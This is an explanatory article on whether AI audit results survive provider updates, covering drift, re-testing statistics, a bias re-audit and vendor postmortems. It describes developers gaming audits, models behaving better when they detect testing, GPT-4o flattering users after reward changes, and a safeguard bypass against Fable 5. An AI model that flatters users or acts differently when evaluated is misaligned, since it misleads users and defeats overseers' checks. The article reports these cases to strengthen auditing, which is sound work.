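# Do AI audit results survive software updates? Surprise re-testing, rotating auditors and hidden test sets

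## What an audit certifies and how an update can undo it

In an audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, someone other than its maker tests it against a stated standard. An employer might commission one to find out whether its hiring software treats men and women alike. A chatbot company might want evidence for customers that its product refuses to help with crimes. The auditor examines the system as it stands at the time of the test, but the developer goes on changing it afterwards. Because the software usually runs on the developer's own computers, a change can reach every user at once without anyone installing anything. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a public log of changes to ChatGPT's models, contain five entries for March 2026, which include the revision of one model under an unchanged name and the withdrawal of three others.

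An audit result may have stopped being true since the auditor recorded it. It may also never have meant much, because a developer that knows who will test its system, when, and with what questions can prepare. Unannounced re-tests, auditors whom the company does not choose or cannot keep, and secret test questions are three safeguards against such preparation. Some have a longer history in fields such as pollution control and company accounting than in AI.

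### What the auditor measures

Definitions of an audit differ mainly in how much independence they require. *AI auditing* (2024) defines an audit as any independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, made for the sake of accountability. An employee of the developer can qualify as an auditor under this definition if they work separately from the team that built the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for checking the companies that build the most capable systems, rejects in-house audit departments as too close to the company. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) divides outside auditors into those hired by the audited organisation and those who are not, such as regulators and journalists. Here, "audit" means a test by either kind of outsider, although it matters a good deal who hires them.

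An audit also needs a stated standard, because without one there is no basis for calling a measurement a pass or a fail. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) treats independence and adherence to a standard as conditions that distinguish an audit from an ordinary evaluation.

Suppose an auditor tests how often a chatbot complies with harmful requests, under a standard that allows at most 5%. She sends 500 such requests and the chatbot answers 20 of them, a failure rate of 4%, so it passes. The audited property is whatever the audit measures, which here is the failure rate and in other audits might be a bias or accuracy score. The auditor has shown only that on one date, under one name and with one set of settings, the system answered 20 of these 500 requests. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, calls an audit result a dated claim about an object that the provider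 controls, and defines the result's "temporal validity" as the period during which it accurately describes what the audited name returns.

That name, or identifier, is what a customer or an auditor types to call a particular model, and it can be either a snapshot, which is meant to stay fixed, or an alias, which the provider redirects to newer models. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a documentation page for customers of its Claude models, explains that claude-sonnet-4-6 is a single fixed snapshot, whereas claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. The two kinds look alike, and Anthropic notes that customers commonly confuse them. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company issued new snapshots for its alias chat-latest three times between late May and early August 2026. An audit of chat-latest in May therefore describes a different model from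 the one a customer would have reached by typing the same name in August.

### The layers that can change

A snapshot solves only part of the problem, because users never deal with the model alone. When someone types a question into a chatbot, routing software may first choose which of several models will handle it. The provider adds its standing instructions before the user's words. Filters may check both the question and the answer, and the model may consult a search engine before answering. An update is any change to what users receive at the end of this chain, and the provider can make one at each of the following layers.

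| Layer | What it is | Example of an update |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, learned in training, with which the model computes its answers | In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, under the same name, to recognise users in distress more accurately |
| System prompt | Instructions that the provider places before every conversation | In January 2026 OpenAI revised the one for GPT-5.2 Instant to give it a more conversational tone |
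| Filters | Separate programs that block certain requests or answers | A provider relaxes a threshold, and questions about explosives that the filter used to stop now reach the model (an invented case) |
| Default settings | Values that apply unless the user picks others | In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question |
| Serving software | The programs that run the model and route requests to it | In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for business customers and left the weights unchanged |
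| Connected tools | Search engines, databases and other programs that the model can call | In June 2026 OpenAI extended its web search tool to return images as well as text |

Many such updates will not change the audited property. A faster server probably won't affect whether a chatbot explains how to make a bomb. But the size or purpose of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic acknowledges that changes to its request router, safety classifiers (a kind of filter) or sampling logic occasionally alter a model's behaviour slightly, even though the weights stay the same. When OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time in January 2026, it also reduced the "extended" setting by mistake, and it restored that setting 25 days later. An accuracy score measured in December for the extended setting might have been wrong during those 25 days.

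A property that an audit certifies can depend on layers outside the model. Suppose that a chatbot's underlying model would answer 40% of the auditor's harmful requests, and that a filter stops nine out of ten of those answers. The auditor sees a failure rate of 4%. If the provider relaxes the filter so that it stops only eight out of ten, the rate doubles to 8%, well over the limit, even though the model hasn't changed. An auditor who recorded only the model's name would have no reason to suspect that the failure rate had changed.

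Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for the way such changes make an audit out of date, and warn that its conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that every certificate list the conditions it depends on, including the model version, the safety configuration and how users reach the system, as well as the kinds of change that would require a new review. They concede that the field has not agreed on how large a change has to be to require one. Facchini distinguishes version drift, in which the provider serves the same model differently under the same identifier, from product drift, in which the provider has replaced or withdrawn the model behind the identifier.

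### Expired results and gamed results

Six months after the audit, journalists might find that the chatbot answers one harmful request in eight. One explanation is that the 4% was correct but is now out of date because the developer relaxed a filter or changed the model. The other is that the developer gamed the audit, improving the result without improving the property being measured. It might have trained the chatbot to refuse those particular 500 requests, or switched on a stricter filter for the week of the test. In that case the 4% never reflected what ordinary users received.

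A developer can game a test without intending to. If test questions circulate on the internet, a developer that collects training text in bulk may pick them up without noticing, and its system will then do better on the test than on similar questions that were not in its training data. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, gives this contamination as a reason for running a new testing programme on data that developers cannot see. An auditor may also test the wrong system by accident, if the trial configuration it receives differs from the public one and nobody has checked whether they match.

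Repeating a test can show that an audit result has expired, but not that it was gamed. If the developer has relaxed a filter, an auditor who sends the 500 requests again will see the failure rate rise. If the developer has trained the chatbot on those requests, the auditor will get the same excellent result as before, and the false finding will look more reliable. Even new questions may draw unusually good behaviour if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

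### When chance looks like a change

Before anyone concludes that a result has expired or that a developer cheated, there is a duller possibility to exclude. The auditor's 500 requests are a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests treating test questions as a random draw from a very large imaginary stock of similar ones, and a different draw would have given a somewhat different score. For a failure rate *p* measured on *n* independent questions, the usual size of this accidental variation, the standard error, is

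√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.04 × 0.96/500) ≈ 0.0088,

or just under 0.9 percentage points. The 95% range extends about two standard errors (1.96, to be exact) to either side of the measured value, so it runs from roughly 2.3% to 5.7%. Auditors who calculate such ranges will capture the true rate about 95 times in 100.

The 5% limit lies inside this range, so a chatbot that hasn't changed can pass one audit and fail the next. If its true failure rate is exactly 4%, a fresh sample of 500 requests will produce more than 25 failures in about one re-test out of ten. A newspaper could wrongly report such a result as a decline in safety.

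Cen and Alur recommend treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor fixes in advance how much evidence would overturn a starting assumption, here that the system has not changed. With 500 fresh requests in each round and true rates near 4%, two results will differ by more than about 2.4 percentage points by chance only one time in twenty. If the auditor reports a change only when the gap is larger than that, her false positive rate, the probability of reporting a change when there was none, is 5%. With this threshold, she will also miss some real changes. She would miss a true doubling from 4% to 8% roughly one time in seven. To detect a rise from 4% to 5% four times out of five, she would need about 6,700 requests per round.

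Even these figures are optimistic if the questions resemble one another. Fifty topics in ten wordings each are not 500 independent questions, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* reports that accounting for such clusters can more than triple the standard error. An auditor can reduce the noise by sending the same requests in both rounds. This removes the luck in which questions are chosen, but not the randomness in the model's answers, since many systems choose their words partly by chance. The result then strictly applies only to those questions. NIST also distinguishes between performance on the questions in a test and performance on all questions of that type. Reusing questions more often also gives the developer more chances to learn them.

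### What each safeguard takes away from the developer

Only a re-test, which repeats all or part of an audit, can show that the earlier result no longer holds. The three safeguards make a first audit or a re-test harder to game by withholding the date, the choice of examiner or the questions.

A developer that knows when an auditor will re-test its system can tighten its filters beforehand and loosen them afterwards. If the re-test is unannounced, the developer has to keep the strict filters on all year or risk being caught. Surprise does not help if the developer has already trained its system on the test questions, or if the auditor is inclined to be lenient. Surprise is also hard to maintain for systems used over the internet, because every test request passes through the developer's own machines, where the auditor's account or the style of her questions may reveal who she is. Brundage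 and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections only in the highest of their four levels of assurance, which they consider infeasible at present.

The choice of auditor matters because auditors decide which requests to include, how to score a half-refusal and how prominently to report an unwelcome finding. An auditor whom the developer selects and pays has reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues point out that a fee that does not depend on the result does not remove this incentive if the auditor hopes for more work. Auditor rotation replaces the auditor, or the person leading the audit, after a set time, which limits how close the auditor and developer can become. The developer can still pick the successor unless a regulator assigns one or one is drawn by lot. Neither rotation nor independent assignment addresses an update made the week after the audit, and an impartial auditor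 can still be fooled by a system that the developer has tuned to the test questions. Replacing auditors also loses experience, which is a concern in a field where few people have the technical skill to do the work.

A hidden holdout set is a collection of test questions that the auditor withholds from the developer so that the developer cannot fit its system to them. It is the most direct safeguard against training on the test, whether deliberate or accidental. If a chatbot does much better on published questions than on hidden ones of equal difficulty, fitting is a likely reason. A developer that knows the test date can still tighten its filters for the occasion, and the auditor must run the hidden questions again, as with any other test, to learn how an updated system performs. Each run risks exposing the questions, because those sent to a developer's servers can end up in its logs. Brundage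 and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent, and suggest that auditors plant marked entries that would later show whether a model had trained on it. Secrecy also means that outsiders cannot read the questions and have to take the auditor's word that they were good.

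## Five providers' models audited again over thirteen months

Facchini repeated an audit over thirteen months, using a simulated investment decision. Facchini instructed each language model to act as an experienced venture capitalist and gave it a short pitch for a start-up that makes an AI language-learning tool. The model answered whether it would invest and, if so, how many euros. Only the founder's name and university varied, so apart from chance, any difference between founders must come from those two details. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and again five weeks later, in October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all.

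### How the test works

The test has a factorial design, meaning it includes every combination of the founder's sex, group and university. The founder is a man or a woman from one of six groups (White American, Latinx, Han Chinese, Kurdish, French or Roma). Three names represent each combination of sex and group, for a total of 36. Each name appears with six universities, an elite and a less prestigious one from each of three countries: Harvard and Utah, Oxford and Sussex, and Tsinghua and the Harbin Institute of Technology. A model judges each of the resulting 216 founders 25 times, so one run of one model produces 5,400 answers.

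The main result is the elite premium, the extra money that a model offers founders from the elite universities, where a refusal counts as zero euros. Facchini expresses it as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the individual amounts spread:

*d* = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) / standard deviation

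In September 2025, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 offered elite founders 16,950 euros more than other founders. The standard deviation of its offers was about 36,000 euros, so the effect size (*d*) was 0.47. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small.

The 5,400 answers are not independent, because they concern only 36 names. If a model favours "Pierre Thomas", that preference will affect all 150 answers about him. Facchini therefore calculates the uncertainty in two ways. The call-level calculation treats every answer as a separate observation, and its conclusions apply only to these names. The name-level calculation treats all answers about one name as a cluster, so its conclusions can extend to other names of the same kind. It is the stricter of the two, and the one to use for claims about founders in general.

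Each run also yields nine effects: the elite premium, a premium for women, five comparisons between origin groups and two between countries of study. Nine independent tests at the usual 5% level would have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive, so Facchini uses the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test when there are many.

### Three of the four original models had gone

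By September 2026, only one of the four models from the first round was still available to Facchini under its old name. Google had shut down gemini-2.0-flash, and Mistral had retired mistral-large-2411. Together AI, the hosting company through which Facchini had used DeepSeek-V3.1, had withdrawn it. OpenAI still offered gpt-4.1, but in October it announced that it would shut the model down in January 2027. Facchini therefore also tested each provider's successor model, and added Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1, which has no 2025 result for comparison. The table gives the elite premium, as Cohen's *d*, in all sixteen runs.

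| Model | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-4.1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| OpenAI gpt-5.6-sol | – | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Google gemini-2.0-flash | 0.42 | shut down 1 June | – |
| Google gemini-3.7-flash | – | 0.41 | replaced 8 October |
| Google gemini-3.8-flash | – | – | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.24 | withdrawn 14 May | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | – | 0.77 | 0.84 |
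| Mistral mistral-large-2411 | 0.23 | retired 31 May | – |
| Mistral mistral-large-2512 | – | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Anthropic claude-fable-5-1 | – | 0.71 | 0.88 |

### One model under an unchanged name

Facchini requested the same dated snapshot of gpt-4.1 in both years, and the saved prompts match exactly, so the wording cannot explain any difference. The elite premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37, or from 16,950 to 12,966 euros. Some other effects changed more. In 2025 the model offered more to founders with French names than to those with White American names (*d* = 0.30), but a year later it no longer did so. A penalty for having studied in China shrank by 60%. A joint test of all nine effects gives *p* = 0.005, so if nothing had changed, differences this large would appear in about one in 200 comparisons.

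An auditor could defend saying that the overall pattern changed, but she could say with much less confidence which of the nine effects did. At call level, the fall in the elite premium survives the Holm correction (*p* = 0.029). At name level, none of the nine changes survives it, and the *p*-value for the fall in the premium is 0.084 before correction and 0.585 after. This doesn't show that the premium stayed the same, because 36 names are too few to detect such a modest change. Facchini calculates that the premium would have had to move by about 0.23 for the corrected name-level test to have a good chance of detecting it.

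In an exploratory breakdown, Harvard's advantage over Utah fell from 29,269 to 17,629 euros, while Oxford's advantage over Sussex and Tsinghua's over Harbin barely changed. If that pattern is real, the gap narrowed mainly between the two American universities, and "the elite premium fell by a fifth" is a poor description of the change.

In the October run, gpt-4.1 had a premium of 0.38, almost the same as five weeks before, so the fall since 2025 looks like more than ordinary variation between runs. Mistral's and DeepSeek's new models also showed no change that remained significant after correction.

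Two other models were less steady. The premium of claude-fable-5-1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that remained significant after correction even at name level. Anthropic's service still returned the same model name, and Facchini had not changed the code or settings. However, the first fifth of the October run took 48 minutes and the remaining four-fifths only 18, so conditions on the provider's side may have shifted partway through. The premium of gpt-5.6-sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17, though not reliably at name level. It had also moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of the September run, which Facchini reads as instability in the model rather than drift.

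Both models' results changed more in five weeks than gpt-4.1's did in a year. An auditor who tested gpt-5.6-sol only in September would have reported a call-level 95% range of 0.29 to 0.40, while testing it only in October would have given 0.12 to 0.22. These ranges account for random variation within one run but not for variation between runs, which Facchini could not estimate from a single repeat. Small, frequent tests would help to distinguish the two kinds of variation.

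### Successors that show the same bias differently

When a provider retires a model, its customers usually move to the successor and may keep relying on the old audit. Tested jointly, the nine effects differed between the old and new models in all four pairs. The clearest case is DeepSeek, whose older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded 30,435 euros more. The successor funded elite founders 33 percentage points more often, but gave those it funded only 9,403 euros more.

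If refusals count as zero euros, DeepSeek's overall elite premium more than doubled, from 31,421 to 75,055 euros. Among funded founders, the gap in amounts received fell by more than two-thirds, so an auditor whose standard limited that gap might have reported a fairer model. DeepSeek's change in the elite premium is the only one that remains statistically significant after correction across all 36 comparisons between old and new models.

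Cohen's *d* can mislead in the other direction. Between Mistral's older model and its successor, the premium rose from *d* = 0.23 to 0.51, but the gap in euros shrank from 24,084 to 19,691. This happened because the successor's offers varied much less, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation makes *d* larger. An auditor would report a worse or a milder bias depending on which measure they recorded.

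These comparisons can't isolate the effect of replacing the model, because Facchini tested the Google, DeepSeek and Mistral successors a year after the originals. Only OpenAI's two models ran on the same day. The successor's elite premium was about 12,000 euros larger, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction. The cause of any difference matters little to a fund that had to switch models anyway, because it would still be relying on a year-old figure for a different model.

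### How much notice providers give

How quickly a customer can replace an expired audit depends partly on how early the provider announces a change. In October 2026 Facchini collected 43 passages about advance notice from the documentation and contracts of the five providers and Together AI. The table compares the notice these companies state for retiring generally available models with the notice they gave for the models in the study.

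| Provider or host | Stated notice | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for gpt-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for mistral-large-2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | no retirement yet |
| Google | none stated | 3.5 months for gemini-2.0-flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | only the removal date of DeepSeek-V3.1 is on record |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare stated notice with actual notice, OpenAI and Mistral gave half the stated period. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for gpt-4.1. Two cases are too few to show a pattern. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire gpt-5.1 on 1 April 2027, which is the full six months' notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page also lists an experimental preview model that received three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy is to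 give previews only about two weeks.

How much notice customers get can also depend on how they access the model. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February. Programmers who called the model from their own software kept access. A company whose staff used the model through ChatGPT would have lost it eleven months before one that had built it into a product.

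All the stated notice periods are far shorter than a year, which is how long New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software. Facchini found that every contract reserves the provider's right to change or discontinue the service, and that none guarantees a stable model or advance warning of changes. The notice periods appear only in documentation, which the provider can edit at any time.

Retirement is a form of product drift with a definite date. Google's redirection of gemini-3.7-flash is another example. Since 8 October 2026, customers who request that model have received gemini-3.8-flash. Google's changelog lists the change, but according to Facchini, the model's response does not show it. After 24 days, an audit of gemini-3.7-flash from 14 September would no longer have described the model customers received under that name.

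Version drift is harder to date. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that these changes can alter an unchanged model's output, but it does not give their dates. Anthropic did date one such change, when it relaunched its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter. Facchini found no document that records a change to gpt-4.1 between the two Septembers.

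### Can a bias outlast the evidence for it?

Facchini concludes from these results that, in general, a bias can persist while the evidence for it expires. Language models learn from similar data, in which investors have long rewarded elite degrees, so the same preference should appear in one model after another. The evidence expires because the auditor has tied it to a single model, which the provider can change or withdraw, a problem Facchini calls "evidence anchoring". Proposed remedies include auditing a provider's successive models as a group and requiring providers to state in every response which model produced it.

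There is good evidence that the bias persists for this one preference. The elite premium was positive in all sixteen runs. In October Facchini also tried five other pitches, from bookkeeping software to a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. Across six models and six pitches, the premium was positive in 35 of 36 combinations and statistically clear in 33. The three combinations without a statistically clear premium all came from gpt-5.6-sol.

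The finding may not extend to other biases. Facchini chose elite education as a test case partly because the preference was large and appeared in every model, which makes its persistence less surprising. The advantage for French names in gpt-4.1 did not last a year. Even for the elite premium, only the direction was stable, while the size ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. If an audit standard limits the size of a bias, the auditor learns little from knowing that its direction has not changed.

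No statistics are needed to show that the evidence expired for three of the four original models, because nobody could reach them through the same name and service any more. The records for gpt-4.1 are weaker. In September 2025 Facchini's software did not save the model name that OpenAI's service returned with each answer, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far. Only the saved program code shows that the requests went to gpt-4.1. Even if they did, nobody can tell from the answers alone whether OpenAI changed how it served the model, which would be version drift, or quietly put a different model behind the name.

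Facchini also framed the theory and the drift predictions after seeing the data from both Septembers, and so describes these two studies as a consistency check rather than a confirmatory test. Only the six-pitch study had a prediction written down beforehand. The prediction was a positive premium in every combination, which gpt-5.6-sol did not meet.

### A dispute about scoring in 2023

Facchini kept the test and the scoring the same throughout. An earlier dispute about GPT-4 shows how much these two choices can affect whether a model seems to have declined. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March and June 2023. They asked the model whether numbers such as 17,077 are prime and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The March version wrote out its steps, while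 the June version usually answered just yes or no.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), objected that the original test had included only prime numbers. They tried 500 composite numbers (products of smaller numbers) and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite". On a test of primes alone, that change looks like a collapse in mathematical ability. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but found no evidence that it had lost a capability.

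The figures of 84% and 51% come from a revised version of the paper, in which half the numbers are composite. There, GPT-4's accuracy on primes fell from about 98% to 2%, while its accuracy on composites rose from 70% to almost 100%. The March version's 70% seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, probably because the two teams chose different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites in a range, more than half of which are even and therefore easy to recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30. An auditor could report a large decline, a modest one or hardly any change, depending on which numbers she picked.

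The results for programming depended on the scoring method. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered and solved the problem fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had added formatting marks around its code, which made the code fail when the researchers passed it directly to an automatic judge. Once they stripped out everything that wasn't code, the June version solved 70% of the problems, against 52% for March. The update was a serious failure for a company whose software feeds the answers straight into another program, but an improvement for a programmer who copies the code by hand. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou called it very difficult to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

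Neither objection explains away the other changes. In the same three months, the share of 100 sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. It also went from answering nearly all the questions in an opinion survey to refusing more than three-quarters. The older GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all the survey questions, but gave a different opinion on 27%. When the researchers ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, only 3% to 7% of its opinions differed, so chance alone cannot explain the change between versions.

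### Harmful answers across eight releases

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) is the closest parallel that audits safety rather than bias or accuracy. Twenty-six specialists wrote 726 prompts designed to draw harmful answers, half with an image and half in text alone. The researchers gave these prompts to four models and later to a newer model from each of the same companies, and human raters judged how harmful the answers were. The share of attacks that succeeded rose in two model families and fell in the other two.

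| Older and newer model | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often, which may help explain the rise. Refusals were always scored as harmless, so a model that refuses less often has more chances to give a harmful answer.

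Differences between raters make the comparison less certain. Seventeen people rated the first round and twelve the second, and one person may pass as harmless what another calls mildly harmful. A stricter second panel could have raised the later figures, although that alone would not explain why two families improved while the other two got worse. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the first round. GPT-4o's failure rate on text-only prompts is 30% in the appendix but 4% in the main text. GPT-5 failed on 26%, which is slightly better than the appendix figure but much worse than the one in the main text. Ford and colleagues use the appendix figures when they compare the generations, as does the table above.

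On those figures, Pixtral was the easiest family to attack in both rounds, followed by Qwen, GPT and Claude. The first round's ranking of the companies was therefore still right a generation later, but a customer who relied on Claude's 9% would have underestimated its successor's failure rate by half.

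## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and changes that passed the developer's tests

The changes that Facchini and Ford and colleagues measured became known months after the companies had made them. A developer can look for changes earlier by testing an update before releasing it. In April 2025 OpenAI put an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, through its usual checks and released it. Within three days the company decided to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that the idea had potential.

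### How the update produced flattery

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. In a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, describes the training in more detail. OpenAI first trains a model on example answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might reflect whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

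The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. To see how this could encourage flattery, suppose the existing signals give a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. If users' ratings count for 30% of the total, the flattering answer scores 6.9 and the frank one 6.8, so training starts to favour the flattering answer. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's explanation has the same form. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. It calls this an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

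### What the tests measured

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics and coding, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. The group seemed to like the new version, and employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back every day. But thumbs-up ratings had helped to train the model and were also among the A/B test's measures, so the test was unlikely to reveal that the model was too agreeable.

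Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand felt it was slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers worried more about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too quick to validate users, and that employees set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, giving more weight to the good test results than to the testers' impressions.

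No release test measured flattery, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made this work part of its release process. It reviewed general behaviour less formally than recognised safety risks. OpenAI could probably have built a test for flattery, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. An auditor who repeated the 500 harmful requests from the earlier example might well have passed the update too, because a refusal rate does not measure flattery.

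### Withdrawal and new release rules

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In its release note, quoted by BGR, the company mentioned only "subtle changes" to the way the model responded. By Sunday, it had concluded from complaints and internal data that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reported on 29 April that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day.

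The version that OpenAI restored also showed some sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the company had gone back to an update from late March because it wanted to keep that update's gains in mathematics, science and coding, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. A re-test for flattery in May could therefore have found a problem even though the withdrawal had gone as planned. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less likely to validate whatever users said.

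OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat faults in personality, reliability or honesty as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would give some updates to volunteers first, in an "alpha" phase, and would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. A promise to announce updates cannot cover changes that the developer does not know it has made. OpenAI accidentally cut GPT-5.2's extended thinking time, and recorded this in its release log only when it reversed the cut.

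### Three serving faults at Anthropic

The GPT-4o update changed the model's weights. A provider can also degrade a model's answers without changing the weights, as happened to Claude in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces users' complaints to three faults in the company's serving software.

The first fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer texts. From 5 August it affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. That share is higher because a person who sends many messages has more chances to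 encounter the fault.

The other two faults arose on 25 or 26 August and affected how Claude chose its words. One was a wrong setting that occasionally gave a high probability to text that didn't belong, so Thai characters could appear in an English answer. The second was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips, and sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler fault until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing it had solved the underlying problem. Anthropic confirmed that this fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models. It didn't publish what share of requests either fault affected.

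Anthropic had tested its models on benchmarks and released changes to small groups first, but the evaluations did not pick up the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer can still earn full marks. Anthropic also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to the conversations where the faults had appeared, and the symptoms varied by platform.

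An outside auditor could have missed the first fault too. If a model fails on 4% of her requests normally and on 50% of those that reach the wrong server, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall failure rate only to 4.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce in 500 requests. Misrouting 16% raises it to 11.4%, which she would almost certainly notice, but only if she tested during that hour. Once a request had reached the wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too, so an auditor might have seen many bad answers or none. These figures leave out that effect, because they assume that each request has the same independent chance of being misrouted.

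What the auditor found would also have depended on how she accessed the model. On Google's cloud service, the misrouting affected fewer than one request in 250,000, and the other two faults did not occur on outside platforms. An auditor testing Sonnet 4 there would have had almost no chance of seeing the faults that Anthropic's direct customers saw, and she would have had no chance if she had run a stored copy of the weights on her own computers.

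### A new filter for Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it deliberately changed how it served the model. It had released the model on 9 June and suspended it three days later, when the US government imposed export controls. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards that got it to identify weaknesses in software. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes no change to the weights, and Gulf News' *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* reports that the underlying model was essentially the same.

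Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would also block harmless programming requests more often. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's scores on Mercor's own benchmarks before and after its return.

| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Software: connecting systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software: diagnosing faults from operating data | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Professional-services tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |

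An auditor who repeated only the professional-services test would have reported no change. One who measured the Amazon technique's success rate would have reported a large improvement, and one who tested fault diagnosis would have reported a steep decline. All three would have been right, because a re-test can detect a change only in the property it measures. Mercor attributes the decline to the filter. That explanation is consistent with the kind of task affected, but comparing results from two dates cannot rule out other changes in how the model was served.

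Even on a single date, the score depends on how the auditor counts blocked requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked ones, and at 56% when each refusal counted as a failure. In Claude Code, only a separate log entry showed that Opus 4.8 had answered, so an auditor who read just the answers could have credited Fable 5 with another model's work. The article notes that testing without the filters would not solve the problem, because the public cannot use that version.

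An auditor therefore needs to test the system through the same route used by the people who will rely on her result. Testing the weights alone can still help her find the cause of a change. If the weights give the same answers as before but the public service does not, she should look for a change in how the model is served.

### How quickly do users notice?

A developer might reply that such mistakes are too brief to matter much to an audit. In a staged release, the developer gives an update to a small group and watches for trouble before extending it to everyone. If a fault gets through, millions of users will soon complain. Some evidence supports this view. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

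Other faults lasted longer. The table adds three changes to Claude Code described in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). Each date range runs from the start of the release to the end of the repair.

| Change | In use | Days |
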